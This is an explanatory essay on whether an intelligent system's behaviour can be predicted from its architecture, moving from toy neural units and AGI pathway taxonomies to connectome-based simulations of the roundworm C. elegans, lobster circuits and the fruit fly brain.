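# How far an intelligent system's behaviour can be predicted from its architecture: from copying the brain to predicting from design

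## What it means to predict behaviour from architecture, and the main positions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can do or learn nearly any intellectual task a person can. People who want to build one, or forecast when someone will, disagree about what they would need to know first. Some would copy a human brain, and think the missing piece is a good enough scan. Others would use the brain's methods without copying a particular brain. A third group expects to start from principles that don't come from biology, and a fourth thinks design matters less than the amount of data and computing power used. Each plan depends on a view about how much of an intelligent system's behaviour anyone can predict from its design.

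Design here means architecture: a system's parts, how they connect, and its learning rule, but not what it has learned. Two children with much the same brain architecture will grow up speaking Finnish or Tamil depending on who raises them, and studying that architecture alone would not show which language each child will speak.

### A network small enough to work through

A brain processes information mainly through neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses, and synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that computation also happens inside the neuron's body and branches, and that around 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common neuromodulators affect how neurons interact. Anyone who wants to copy a brain has to find out how much of this detail matters.

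An artificial neural network copies the brain only in outline. It consists of simple units, each of which takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The weights play roughly the role that synapse strengths play in a brain. The resemblance is now mostly historical. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) traces the idea to a 1943 model of the neuron and adds that modern networks no longer draw on it.

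The smallest useful case is one unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and otherwise outputs 0. With both weights at 1 and the bias b at −1, it computes the logical function AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the bias at 0, it computes OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. The architecture is the same in both cases, so knowing it is not enough to predict which of the two functions the unit computes.

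The architecture does rule some behaviour out. For example, Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that no choice of weights lets a single unit compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It must output 0 on (0,0), so b cannot be positive. It must output 1 on (1,0) and (0,1), so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is positive too, and the unit outputs 1 on (1,1), where XOR requires 0. This prediction follows from the architecture alone, so it needs no measurements and holds for any training data, but it covers only what the system will never do.

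Two more units between input and output remove the obstacle. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin give, the middle units compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output unit computes max(0, h₁ − 2h₂), which is XOR. Changing nothing except the output unit's two weights turns the same network into OR or AND:

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Weights 1, −2 (XOR) | Weights 1, −1 (OR) | Weights 0, 1 (AND) |
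|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In practice, people rarely set weights by hand. They train the network, which means adjusting its weights on data so that it does better at a set task. An old, simple rule for training a single unit adds the inputs to the weights and 1 to the bias when the output is 0 but should be 1, and subtracts them when the output is 1 but should be 0. For example, this rule can train the AND unit to compute OR. On the input (1,0), the unit outputs 0 but should output 1, so the weights become 2 and 1 and the bias becomes 0. After this one correction, the unit computes OR on all four inputs.

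Large networks learn by a smoother version of the same process. A number called the loss measures how badly the network does, and each training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The wider sense of architecture, which includes the learning rule, is more convenient for brains, because the wiring and the means of changing it develop together as a brain grows.

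In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more likely, without being given the right answer. *Four Paths to AI* (Connell and Livingston, 2007) describes this as giving the learner guidance about which situations are good and which are bad, and letting it work out how to respond.

### Four things a prediction can be about

People who talk about predicting an intelligent system may mean any of four things: predicting whether it will work at all, how well it will perform, what it will output on a given input, or what it will pursue. For example, when someone drives a friend to the airport, a mechanic who has checked the car can predict that it will run, and a person who has timed the trip a hundred times can predict how long it takes on average. Predicting which way the driver will turn at the next junction is a different task,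 and so is predicting where the driver is trying to go.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an example of predicting an outcome without being able to predict the actions that lead to it. A visitor is being driven to the airport by a friend. The visitor cannot predict a single turn, but knows before getting into the car that it will end up at the airport. To know this, the visitor only needs to know that the friend wants to get there and is a competent driver who knows the city.

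Knowing that a design can perform a task is much weaker than knowing that it will. In 1969, a person who knew the target function could build a layered network for XOR by hand, but as the textbook chapter *Breaking Through* explains, no broadly effective method existed for finding the weights automatically. *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks* (Yang, 2025) makes the same distinction for a much more general result: one hidden layer is enough to represent an approximation of any function, "not learn" it.

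Performance is nearly always measured as an average, so predicting it doesn't tell us what a system will do in a single case. The two-input unit shows why. Suppose it is trained only on (0,0), where the right output is 0, and (1,1), where it is 1. An AND unit and an OR unit both score perfectly on those examples but give different outputs for (0,1). Neither the architecture nor the data determines which one the unit learns. That depends on where the weights happened to start and on any inductive bias in the design, a built-in tendency to learn some solutions rather than others.

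Large networks with the same architecture can also behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained image classifiers while changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The resulting models differed substantially on stress tests with corrupted pictures, because the ordinary task had hardly distinguished between them. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained networks with identical starting weights to judge whether two shapes were the same, and varied only the order of the examples. For the two best-generalizing combinations of model and training set, most of the five runs carried the rule over to three unfamiliar sets of shapes, but one run of one model and two of the other did substantially worse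 on all three. The runs of each model shared an architecture, so nobody could have told the good runs from the bad by inspecting it. This matters in practice to the people whom models make predictions about. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out that retraining with another setup, on another part of the data, changes the prediction for certain individuals.

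Better measurement closes some of this gap. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues for measuring capabilities instead of average scores, using the example of an athlete. One who can reliably clear two metres will clear a bar at 1.90 and fail at 2.10, whereas knowing that the athlete has cleared 85% of all attempts is little help in predicting either result. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test in which unaided people guessed GPT-4's success on single questions only marginally better than chance, but it also describes "assessors", models trained on a system's past results, that do far better. Assessors learn from the system's record and need not use any information about its architecture. They predict whether an answer will be right, which leaves most of the content of an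 essay or a plan unpredicted.

Observing a system's outputs is also not enough to establish what it will pursue. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) formally analyses the case where an observer watches an AI act in one environment and wants to predict what it will do after the environment changes. Two different internal models of the world can fit all the observed behaviour but favour different decisions after the change. The paper therefore defines a modest standard, weak predictability, which is met if the observer can rule out at least one decision with certainty.

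Knowing a system's goal does not reveal its individual outputs either. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that anyone who could predict every move of a chess program stronger than any human could play at its level by making those moves. A weaker player can therefore be confident that the program will win without being able to predict how. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay gives the simpler example of a thermostat. Setting it to 20°C makes the room's temperature predictable, but when the heating comes on depends on the weather. The example also shows why an architecture may not fully reveal a system's goal. A thermostat's wiring diagram shows that it will hold some temperature steady, but the temperature depends on the dial setting, which is not in the diagram.

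*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) drew similar distinctions in describing three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. The first is to trace the machine's physics, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice because there are too many variables. The second is to follow the program, which gives the right answer as long as nothing breaks down. The third is to work out the most rational move given the aim of winning, which gives the wrong answer wherever the program has a weakness. Dennett thought the best machines of the day were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the program. He could still count the program as part of the design, since people had written it. The difficulty is deeper for trained networks because the nearest thing they have to a program is their weights, which people did not write.

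### Training, tuning and fitting

People who think a system's architecture predicts much of its behaviour sometimes add that it does so without heavy tuning. "Heavy tuning" can refer to how much the system had to learn, how many designs the builders tried before one worked, or how many constants the forecaster adjusted to make a theory give the right results.

In the small example, training is the correction that turned AND into OR. In tuning, the builders choose how many units to use and how large a correction to make, run the training, look at the result and try again. Simon and colleagues call these choices hyperparameters, and they concede that the field found its training methods largely by trial and error. In fitting, an observer who has seen only the unit's answers writes down a formula and adjusts its constants until it matches those answers, without changing anything in the system.

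A system can need a lot of one of these and little of another. Language models need an enormous amount of training, yet a scaling law, a formula with a few fitted constants, can predict their loss from their size, their data and the computation used. Those constants come from measurement. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet derive the law's exponents in advance across realistic settings. By contrast, a copy of an adult brain that captured the synapses might need no training but a great many fitted constants for whatever the scan had missed.

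Theory has so far saved builders the most work in tuning. The best learning rate (the size of each training step) normally shifts as a network gets wider, so builders of a large model would have to search for it again, using a lot of compute. A mathematical analysis of very wide networks led to a way of scaling the weights and step sizes that keeps the best rate nearly constant. Builders can now tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one.

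Fitting calls for the most suspicion, because a formula with enough free constants will match almost any set of observations. The match is poor evidence unless the formula also holds for observations that weren't used to set the constants. Tuning can mislead in a similar way. If a team reports the design that worked but not the forty that failed, readers will overestimate how predictable the success was.

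### The map of positions

Plans for AGI range roughly from those that copy most from the brain to those that copy nothing, and Eth's three pathways cover most of this range. Whole brain emulation scans a particular person's brain and runs the resulting model as software. Neuromorphic AGI, often called brain-like AGI, borrows key features of the brain's architecture. De novo AGI uses algorithms that programmers devise themselves. Eth ranks emulation as the safest of the three and neuromorphic AGI as the least safe. According to Eth, all three need computing hardware, and de novo AGI also needs AI research. The two brain-based routes need neuroscience, but emulation needs more knowledge of details, while neuromorphic AGI needs more conceptual understanding. Emulation probably also needs probes small enough to record activity inside a living brain.

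Two further positions do not fit on that line, because they concern what matters in a design, not where it comes from. One holds that a good theory could predict much of a system's behaviour from its architecture with little tuning. Simon and colleagues are the most systematic defenders of something close to this. They expect a "mechanics" of learning built from first principles, and can point to cases where it already exists. For example, if a network's weights barely change during training, its behaviour reduces to a solvable equation, and theorists can calculate its average error on new data from the architecture and the statistics of the data. But such networks do not form new internal features as ordinary ones do, and forming these features is much of what makes deep learning work. Simon and colleagues also aim for less than the general position claims. Their theory requires data as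 an input alongside architecture, they seek to predict only coarse averages, and they consider a model's personality and goals the furthest from what the theory covers.

The other position is that data and computation matter more than architecture. Its supporters can cite the long argument over whether convolutional networks, which build in assumptions about images, beat the more general transformers at computer vision. Simon and colleagues report that the two perform about equally when computation, amount of data and training recipe are the same. This is good evidence about how well systems perform, but it has little bearing on what goals they will pursue.

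A decade before Eth, Connell and Livingston classified approaches differently in a position statement for the 2008 AGI-08 conference. They grouped researchers by what those researchers think is missing. Some want a "silver bullet", one more mechanism such as better logic or a body, but they may have chosen the wrong mechanism. Some stress "core values", a central organizing principle from which the rest should follow, but a bad choice of principle undermines everything built on it. Believers in "emergence" think we already have the essentials and only need more knowledge, speed or experience. That worked for the chess machine Deep Blue, but elsewhere the belief can become a matter of faith. The "emulation" camp copies something that already works. Since it has no theory, it cannot easily tell which details matter, and Connell and Livingston give the example of aeroplanes, which turned out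 not to need feathers.

| Position | What the builder needs most | In Eth | In Connell and Livingston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a particular brain | Scans, detailed neuroscience, hardware | Whole brain emulation | Emulation |
| Reuse the brain's principles | Conceptual neuroscience | Neuromorphic AGI | Emulation or core values |
| Use other principles | A theory of intelligence, AI research | De novo AGI | Silver bullets or core values |
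| Predict from architecture | A theory of learning | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Rely on data and computation | Scale | Hardware, an input to every path | Emergence |

The two classifications differ most in how they treat the brain and scale. Connell and Livingston's emulation category includes both detailed simulations of neurons and robots that learn as dogs or children do, so it covers what Eth separates into copying a brain and borrowing from it. They put Jeff Hawkins's *On Intelligence*, a book about general principles of the brain, under core values. Scale is a separate category in their scheme but only an ingredient in Eth's. In 2007 they also classed neural networks as emulation, as a more "biologically-faithful substrate", whereas ten years later Eth treated machine learning as the usual starting point for AGI designed without drawing on the brain.

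Neither classification includes the view that behaviour can be predicted from architecture, because both sort plans for building intelligent systems and this view is about what we can know about them. Someone could hold this view about a copied brain or a transformer. Connell and Livingston end with the questions that such a view would have to answer. They ask the emergence camp whether anyone can tell in advance if performance will level off as resources grow, and they ask the emulation camp how anyone would know that a model is "faithful enough".

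## The roundworm: a complete wiring diagram that does not yet predict behaviour

The longest-running attempt to copy a brain uses *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, which differ so little from worm to worm that biologists have named every one. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. It was the first such map, known as a connectome. Decades later, nobody can use it to predict what a worm will do, which suggests that wiring alone is not enough to predict behaviour. The best simulations reproduce one or two kinds of movement, after a lot of fitting.

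A real worm does much more. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes worms that crawl, reverse and turn, follow traces of salt, seek a preferred temperature, sleep, and learn to avoid smells previously paired with harm.

The map had faults, but they probably don't explain the failure. White's group pieced it together from five animals, including a larva and a male, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that a major gap remained in the wiring of the ventral nerve cord. Other groups have since mapped all or much of the brain in about ten more worms, and Zanichelli and colleagues think further maps may add little because the wiring is so similar in every worm.

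### What the map leaves out

A connectome of the two-input unit described earlier would show its inputs, but not whether it computes AND or OR. David Dalrymple, who led a worm project at MIT, made the same point by comparing a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed and only the wires left (quoted in the LessWrong post *Whole Brain Emulation*, 2021).

The wiring diagram does not show the strength of each synapse. Modellers often use the number of synapses between two neurons as a stand-in, but Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, warn that these counts do not translate directly into working strengths. The diagram also leaves out the sign, meaning whether a signal excites or inhibits the next neuron. Researchers can guess the sign from the genes active in each neuron, but the guess can be wrong. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal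 propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, give the neuron AFD as an example. AFD is equipped to inhibit its neighbour AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases peptides (short chains of amino acids).

The map also lacks each neuron's electrical properties, such as how much charge its membrane stores and how strongly it responds to a given input. In most worm neurons, voltage rises and falls gradually, rather than in the brief pulses typical of larger brains. An electron microscope can't show the shape of that response because it works only on dead, sliced tissue. Researchers can measure it in living cells by attaching electrodes, but the practical limit is about three neurons at a time, according to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk.

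Some signals travel outside the wiring. Peptides can drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the worm's genome encodes more than 300 of these peptides, and biologists have identified 461 matching peptide-receptor pairs.

Finally, worms learn. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) notes that learning can happen within a minute-long trial and that some memories last up to a day. A connectome records the connections at one moment and contains no rule for how they change. If architecture includes the learning rule, a connectome is only part of the worm's architecture, so the failure to predict behaviour from it doesn't show that a full description of the design would also fail.

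### Stimulating the neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues measured directly how signals travel in the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. They held each worm still but awake under a microscope and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. Across 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all pairs in the head. Stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other in 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%.

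They then simulated the network to work out what responses the wiring would predict, since a signal can take indirect routes as well as direct connections. They stimulated each neuron in the simulation, taking the connection strengths from the connectome, the signs from gene data and the timing from common assumptions. Real responses tended to be larger where the simulation predicted large ones, but it predicted the size of responses badly across all pairs of neurons. Its R², a score that is 1 for a perfect fit, was below 0, which means it did worse than assuming the average response every time.

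The team tested whether the mismatch could be explained by wrong connection strengths and signs alone. They let every existing connection take whatever strength and sign best matched the measurements, without adding any connections. The match improved but stayed poor. This suggests that whole routes are missing from the map, so measuring the missing strengths may not be enough to complete it.

The team found some of those routes by studying mutant worms that are defective in releasing peptides and similar chemicals outside synapses. The mutants' responses agreed better with anatomy, though still not well, and 53 pairs of neurons had a functional connection in ordinary worms but none in the mutants. RID, a neuron with only a few weak outgoing synapses, set off strong responses in three types of neuron for which the wiring predicted none, and those responses shrank or vanished in the mutants.

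Some of the mismatch may have causes other than the map. The simulation's assumed timings could be wrong, and the engineered worms crawled at only about 0.02 millimetres a second, against 0.15 for normal ones. The same pair of neurons also often responded differently from one trial to the next. But many directly wired pairs passed a statistical test for having no functional connection, and that discrepancy does not depend on the simulation.

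### What the simulations had to fit

The simulated worm built by OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, can perform basic crawling. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals in the simulation run from the neurons to the body but not back. Electrical recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let charge through a neuron's membrane, so the project inferred values for others from related channels in other species.

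In 2024 a team from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University introduced BAAIWorm, a model that connects a simulated nervous system to a body with 96 muscles, surrounded by fluid. As the body moves, the concentration of food around it changes, and this feeds back to the neurons. The simulated worm zigzags towards food, as real worms do. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes the network as the entire 302-neuron system, but Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 neurons and list the full network among the remaining challenges.

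The connectome constrained which of BAAIWorm's neurons connect. The team checked its models of five neurons against electrical recordings and set the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. It then adjusted the weights and delays of the connections until the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together much as it does in recordings, without strictly requiring the synapses to match their known transmitters. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, note that the fitting emphasised coordinated forward movement. BAAIWorm's zigzag is therefore weak evidence that wiring predicts movement. *The digital sphinx* (2026) showed that, with enough training, a worm's connectome can even make a fly's body walk. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025), an essay by a former worm researcher,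 complains that BAAIWorm can only zigzag forward and, worse, cannot learn.

Morrison and Young took on a smaller problem, the worm's switching between crawling forward and backing up. They simulate 15 neurons that play central roles in these movements, and take the activity of 112 others from recordings of live worms. The activity xᵢ of each simulated neuron changes according to

τ dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ max(0, xⱼ)

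The first term on the right describes the neuron on its own, which settles into either a low or a high state, and a bias inside fᵢ favours one of them. The second term covers gap junctions, direct electrical contacts that make two neurons' activity more similar. The third covers chemical synapses, which in this model act only when the sending neuron's activity is above zero.

The connectome supplies the gap junction weights W and shows which of the synaptic weights A must be zero. The network's other parameters had to be fitted. The remaining values of A, including their signs, and the biases came from regression on 22 recordings. The value of β, 10, came from a search over possible values. Morrison and Young chose τ so that the simulated neurons would switch, on average, at the same speed as real ones.

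With these values, the model switches between forward and reverse at seemingly random moments, and its activity closely resembles the recordings. The average switching speed is not evidence for the model, because it was one of the quantities that were fitted, but the pattern of switching is more impressive. The model still needs a living worm's neural activity as input, so it cannot predict a worm's behaviour from design.

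A newer model relies less on recordings but also predicts less. In *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) simulate 279 neurons with the mapped connections. Electrical measurements to confirm which neurons excite others and which inhibit them are still lacking, so they follow the convention that 26 inhibit and the rest excite. When they stimulate neurons in the model, the neurons involved in crawling mostly fall into distinct groups that respond together. The main findings held when they replaced the convention with estimates from gene data. The wiring therefore seems to carry coarse information about which neurons work together, but Sar and colleagues still call the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour unresolved.

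*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) tested whether the worm's wiring is useful for computing in general. The experiment kept the connectome fixed and trained only a small output layer on tasks inspired by neuroscience. Randomly wired networks of the same size often did better. A worm does not face these tasks, and the scores depended heavily on the set-up, so the result is weak evidence about how well the wiring suits a worm's own life.

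### Many settings, one rhythm

Even if a simulation moved exactly like a worm, its builders couldn't conclude that they had found the worm's settings. The best demonstration comes from a small circuit in crabs and lobsters that produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of three bursts of activity that drives part of the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, including zero, and each neuron five or six versions with different electrical properties. They then simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 combinations.

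About 20% of the circuits produced the three bursts in the right order. A stricter test compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, every feature fell within the natural range.

So the wiring plan was not enough to predict the rhythm. Most circuits built on it fired in the wrong order, burst irregularly or had silent neurons. Some circuits with identical synapses behaved very differently because their neurons had different electrical properties. The rhythm was not enough to infer the settings either, because all 150 combinations of neurons turned up among the successful circuits, and six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths. The seventh, from the neuron LP to the neuron PY, was nearly always weak in the successful circuits, as it is in the real animal.

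Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether real circuits vary this much, and whether searching a database of models is a good way to find out. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) used simulated evolution instead of a database and still found wide variation. In circuits with similar rhythms, seven of 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their allowed range. This doesn't settle how much real lobsters vary, but either way, matching behaviour leaves a modeller with too many candidate models.

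Disturbing a circuit can narrow them down. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) points out that circuits with the same normal output may respond differently to an injected current, which exposes differences in their connections. This is a good reason to stimulate the worm's neurons, as Randi and colleagues did, rather than just watch them.

### Forty years without a simulated worm

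In 2011 Jeff Kaufman reviewed three earlier worm projects on LessWrong, found that none had got very far, and guessed that whole brain emulation was probably hundreds of years away. Dalrymple replied that he expected to finish his work on the worm in two or three years. He gave a 76% chance of a complete functional simulation by mid-2014 and 99.8% by 2020. He left his project in 2012, and *Whole Brain Emulation* found that there was still no working simulation a decade after the exchange.

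Optimists reply that hardly anyone tried, and that those who did started too early. Dalrymple later said that a million dollars of early funding would have kept his project going. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating the brain of any species. The Asterisk essay, whose author is building a worm simulation, argues that the tools for watching a whole living nervous system were not ready in 2013. Better fluorescent indicators and faster microscopes arrived over the next few years. Even now, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no large dataset records 90% of the worm's neurons.

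This explains the past failures well but is less reassuring as a forecast, because Dalrymple was also relying on new optical tools when he gave his 99.8%. The plan in Asterisk also assumes that the pessimists are largely right about wiring. It calls for fitting models to recordings from thousands of worms, using machine learning to work out the strength of every connection and the electrical properties of every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one group that trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring, and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to roughly two minutes would take an estimated 8,400 worms.

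Kaufman proposed a test in 2014 that would help answer Connell and Livingston's question about when a copy is faithful enough. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus one way and a second group to respond the opposite way, then scan both groups and check whether each simulated worm responds as its original did. None of the models described here could pass, because none takes its settings from one particular worm.

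Research on the worm suggests that people who hope to reach AGI by copying a human brain will need more than a scan of its wiring. Some of the difficulty may be specific to worms, since Randi and colleagues note that drifting peptides may work especially well in such a small body. But a human connectome would still lack the strengths and signs of the connections and the electrical properties of the neurons. Recording a whole human brain as they recorded the worm's is out of reach, because light penetrates only about three quarters of a millimetre into brain tissue, according to Asterisk. Anyone copying a human brain would need a way to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, and would have to develop it in animals small enough to check the inferences against recordings.

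## The fruit fly: how much the wiring gives and how much the fitting adds

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has several hundred times as many neurons as the roundworm, but its wiring has turned out to be a better guide to its behaviour. A simulation of the fly's brain built from the wiring and a single fitted constant can often predict which neurons will make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. But in the most thorough test so far, wiring alone could not make a simulated fly walk or stay upright in the air. In the best-known video of a simulated fly walking, a trained controller moves the legs.

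### One constant for a whole brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's central brain. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, taken from earlier experiments and models. They took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the connectome and made the strength of each connection proportional to that number. To decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to, they used a program's prediction of which transmitter it releases.

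Each simulated neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models that biologists find plausible. Its voltage v drifts back to a resting value of −52 millivolts (mV) when nothing disturbs it, and incoming signals push it up or down. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires a pulse and v returns to −52. With time in milliseconds, the equations are

20 dv/dt = g − (v + 52)

5 dg/dt = −g

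Here g is the input still acting on the neuron. Each time a neighbour fires, g rises (if the neighbour is excitatory) or falls (if it is inhibitory) by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two.

Suppose one excitatory neighbour has 100 synapses onto a resting neuron. A single pulse raises g by 27.5 mV, but g fades quickly and v responds slowly. The voltage therefore rises only about 4.3 mV, peaks near −47.7 mV after 9 milliseconds, and falls back without the neuron firing. A second pulse 10 milliseconds after the first starts from a higher voltage and pushes the neuron past the −45 mV threshold about 3 milliseconds later. The neighbour would need at least 162 synapses to fire a resting neuron with one pulse.

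Shiu and colleagues fitted only one constant, the 0.275. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 fires at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest part of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart. The model therefore doesn't predict MN9's response to sugar, but it does predict which neurons carry the signal. The result also depends on the connection strengths. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 simulations after the team shuffled them at random.

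Some of the successful predictions were unexpected. Biologists had linked taste neurons that carry the receptor Ir94e to attraction to low levels of salt. In the simulation, these neurons suppressed MN9 but did not silence it when the sugar signal was strong. When the team switched on the same neurons in living flies, the flies became less likely to reach for weak sugar water but still took strong sugar water.

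The simulation also succeeded on the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that triggers this grooming. The first group has 103 synapses onto aBN1 and the second has 78. In the simulation, only the first group strongly excited aBN1, and recordings from living flies showed the same. The synapse counts alone would have suggested that both groups excite it. The second group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit aBN1, which may explain why it doesn't excite aBN1 strongly.

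### What the 91% measures

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct. People have often taken figures like this as a measure of how accurately the model predicts behaviour. The website Human Progress, for example, wrote that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy".

That 95% probably comes from one part of the study, a screen of 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region. The team engineered flies so that light would switch on one cell type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. It lifted for 10 of the 11 cell types that the model predicted would lift it, and for 4 of the other 95. The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%, but predicting that no cell type would lift the proboscis would have been right for 92, or 87%. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 cell types that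 do lift it, with only one false alarm. Without this screen, the share of correct predictions falls from 91% to 84%.

Most of the predictions are about whether a single neuron responds to a taste, or whether switching it on or off changes one movement. The model has no body and cannot predict what a fly will do over the next minute. The team chose feeding and antennal grooming because biologists already knew a lot about the inputs and outputs of both circuits.

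Some of the model's errors probably come from what it leaves out. In living flies, switching on a cell type called Phantom lifts the proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron. In the simulation every neuron stays silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit and the model misses the effect. The model also failed on Usnea, a cell type that appears to act through peptides, which the model doesn't include.

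The one fitted constant mattered less than the assumption that the transmitter glutamate always inhibits neurons. The model still got 88% of predictions right when the team raised the constant by 30%, and 85% when they lowered it by 30%. In flies, glutamate can either excite or inhibit. When the team assumed instead that it excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the screen's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 16%.

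These results look far better than the worm's, partly because the tests differed. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across thousands of pairs of neurons. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two circuits, and they do not expect their model's firing rates to be accurate.

### Training the constants that nobody can measure

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that all neurons are alike. It models the motion-detecting part of the visual system with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome fixed which neurons connect and with how many synapses, and gene data fixed whether each connection excites or inhibits. The team still had to estimate how fast each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, and how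 strong a single synapse is between any two types. Because all neurons of one type share these values, the model has just 734 free constants. Without the connectome, the team would have had to estimate more than a million.

They trained the model by feeding film clips into its light-sensing cells and adjusting the 734 constants until a small second network could calculate how each part of the picture was moving. The second network received the simulated neurons' activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from real neurons, so those recordings could be used to test the model.

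The team trained 50 versions and concentrated on the ten that did the task best. For 32 cell types, biologists already knew whether the cell responds more to light turning on or off. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion and that the cells feeding into them have no preferred direction of motion. The models broadly agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies, with occasional misses such as the response of Tm4 cells to brief flashes.

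The motion predictions needed both the detailed wiring and the training, as the team found by removing each in turn. Models with the real wiring and random constants still predicted which cells prefer light and which prefer dark, but they did badly on the direction of motion. Trained models predicted activity poorly when their map showed only which cell types connect, not which individual neurons.

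Training models built on the fly's wiring did not always produce the fly's own solution. A cell type called T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. In the 50 trained models, T4c preferred upward motion in one group, downward motion in a second, and no direction in a third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so models that had the direction backwards did the task almost as well as models that had it right. Recordings of T4c are enough to rule out the wrong groups, which also corrects the predictions for two of the cell types that feed into T4c.

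Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar have studied theoretically how many neurons a modeller has to record before the wiring predicts the activity of the rest. According to the summary of this line of work in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, a wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can determine which one actually occurs.

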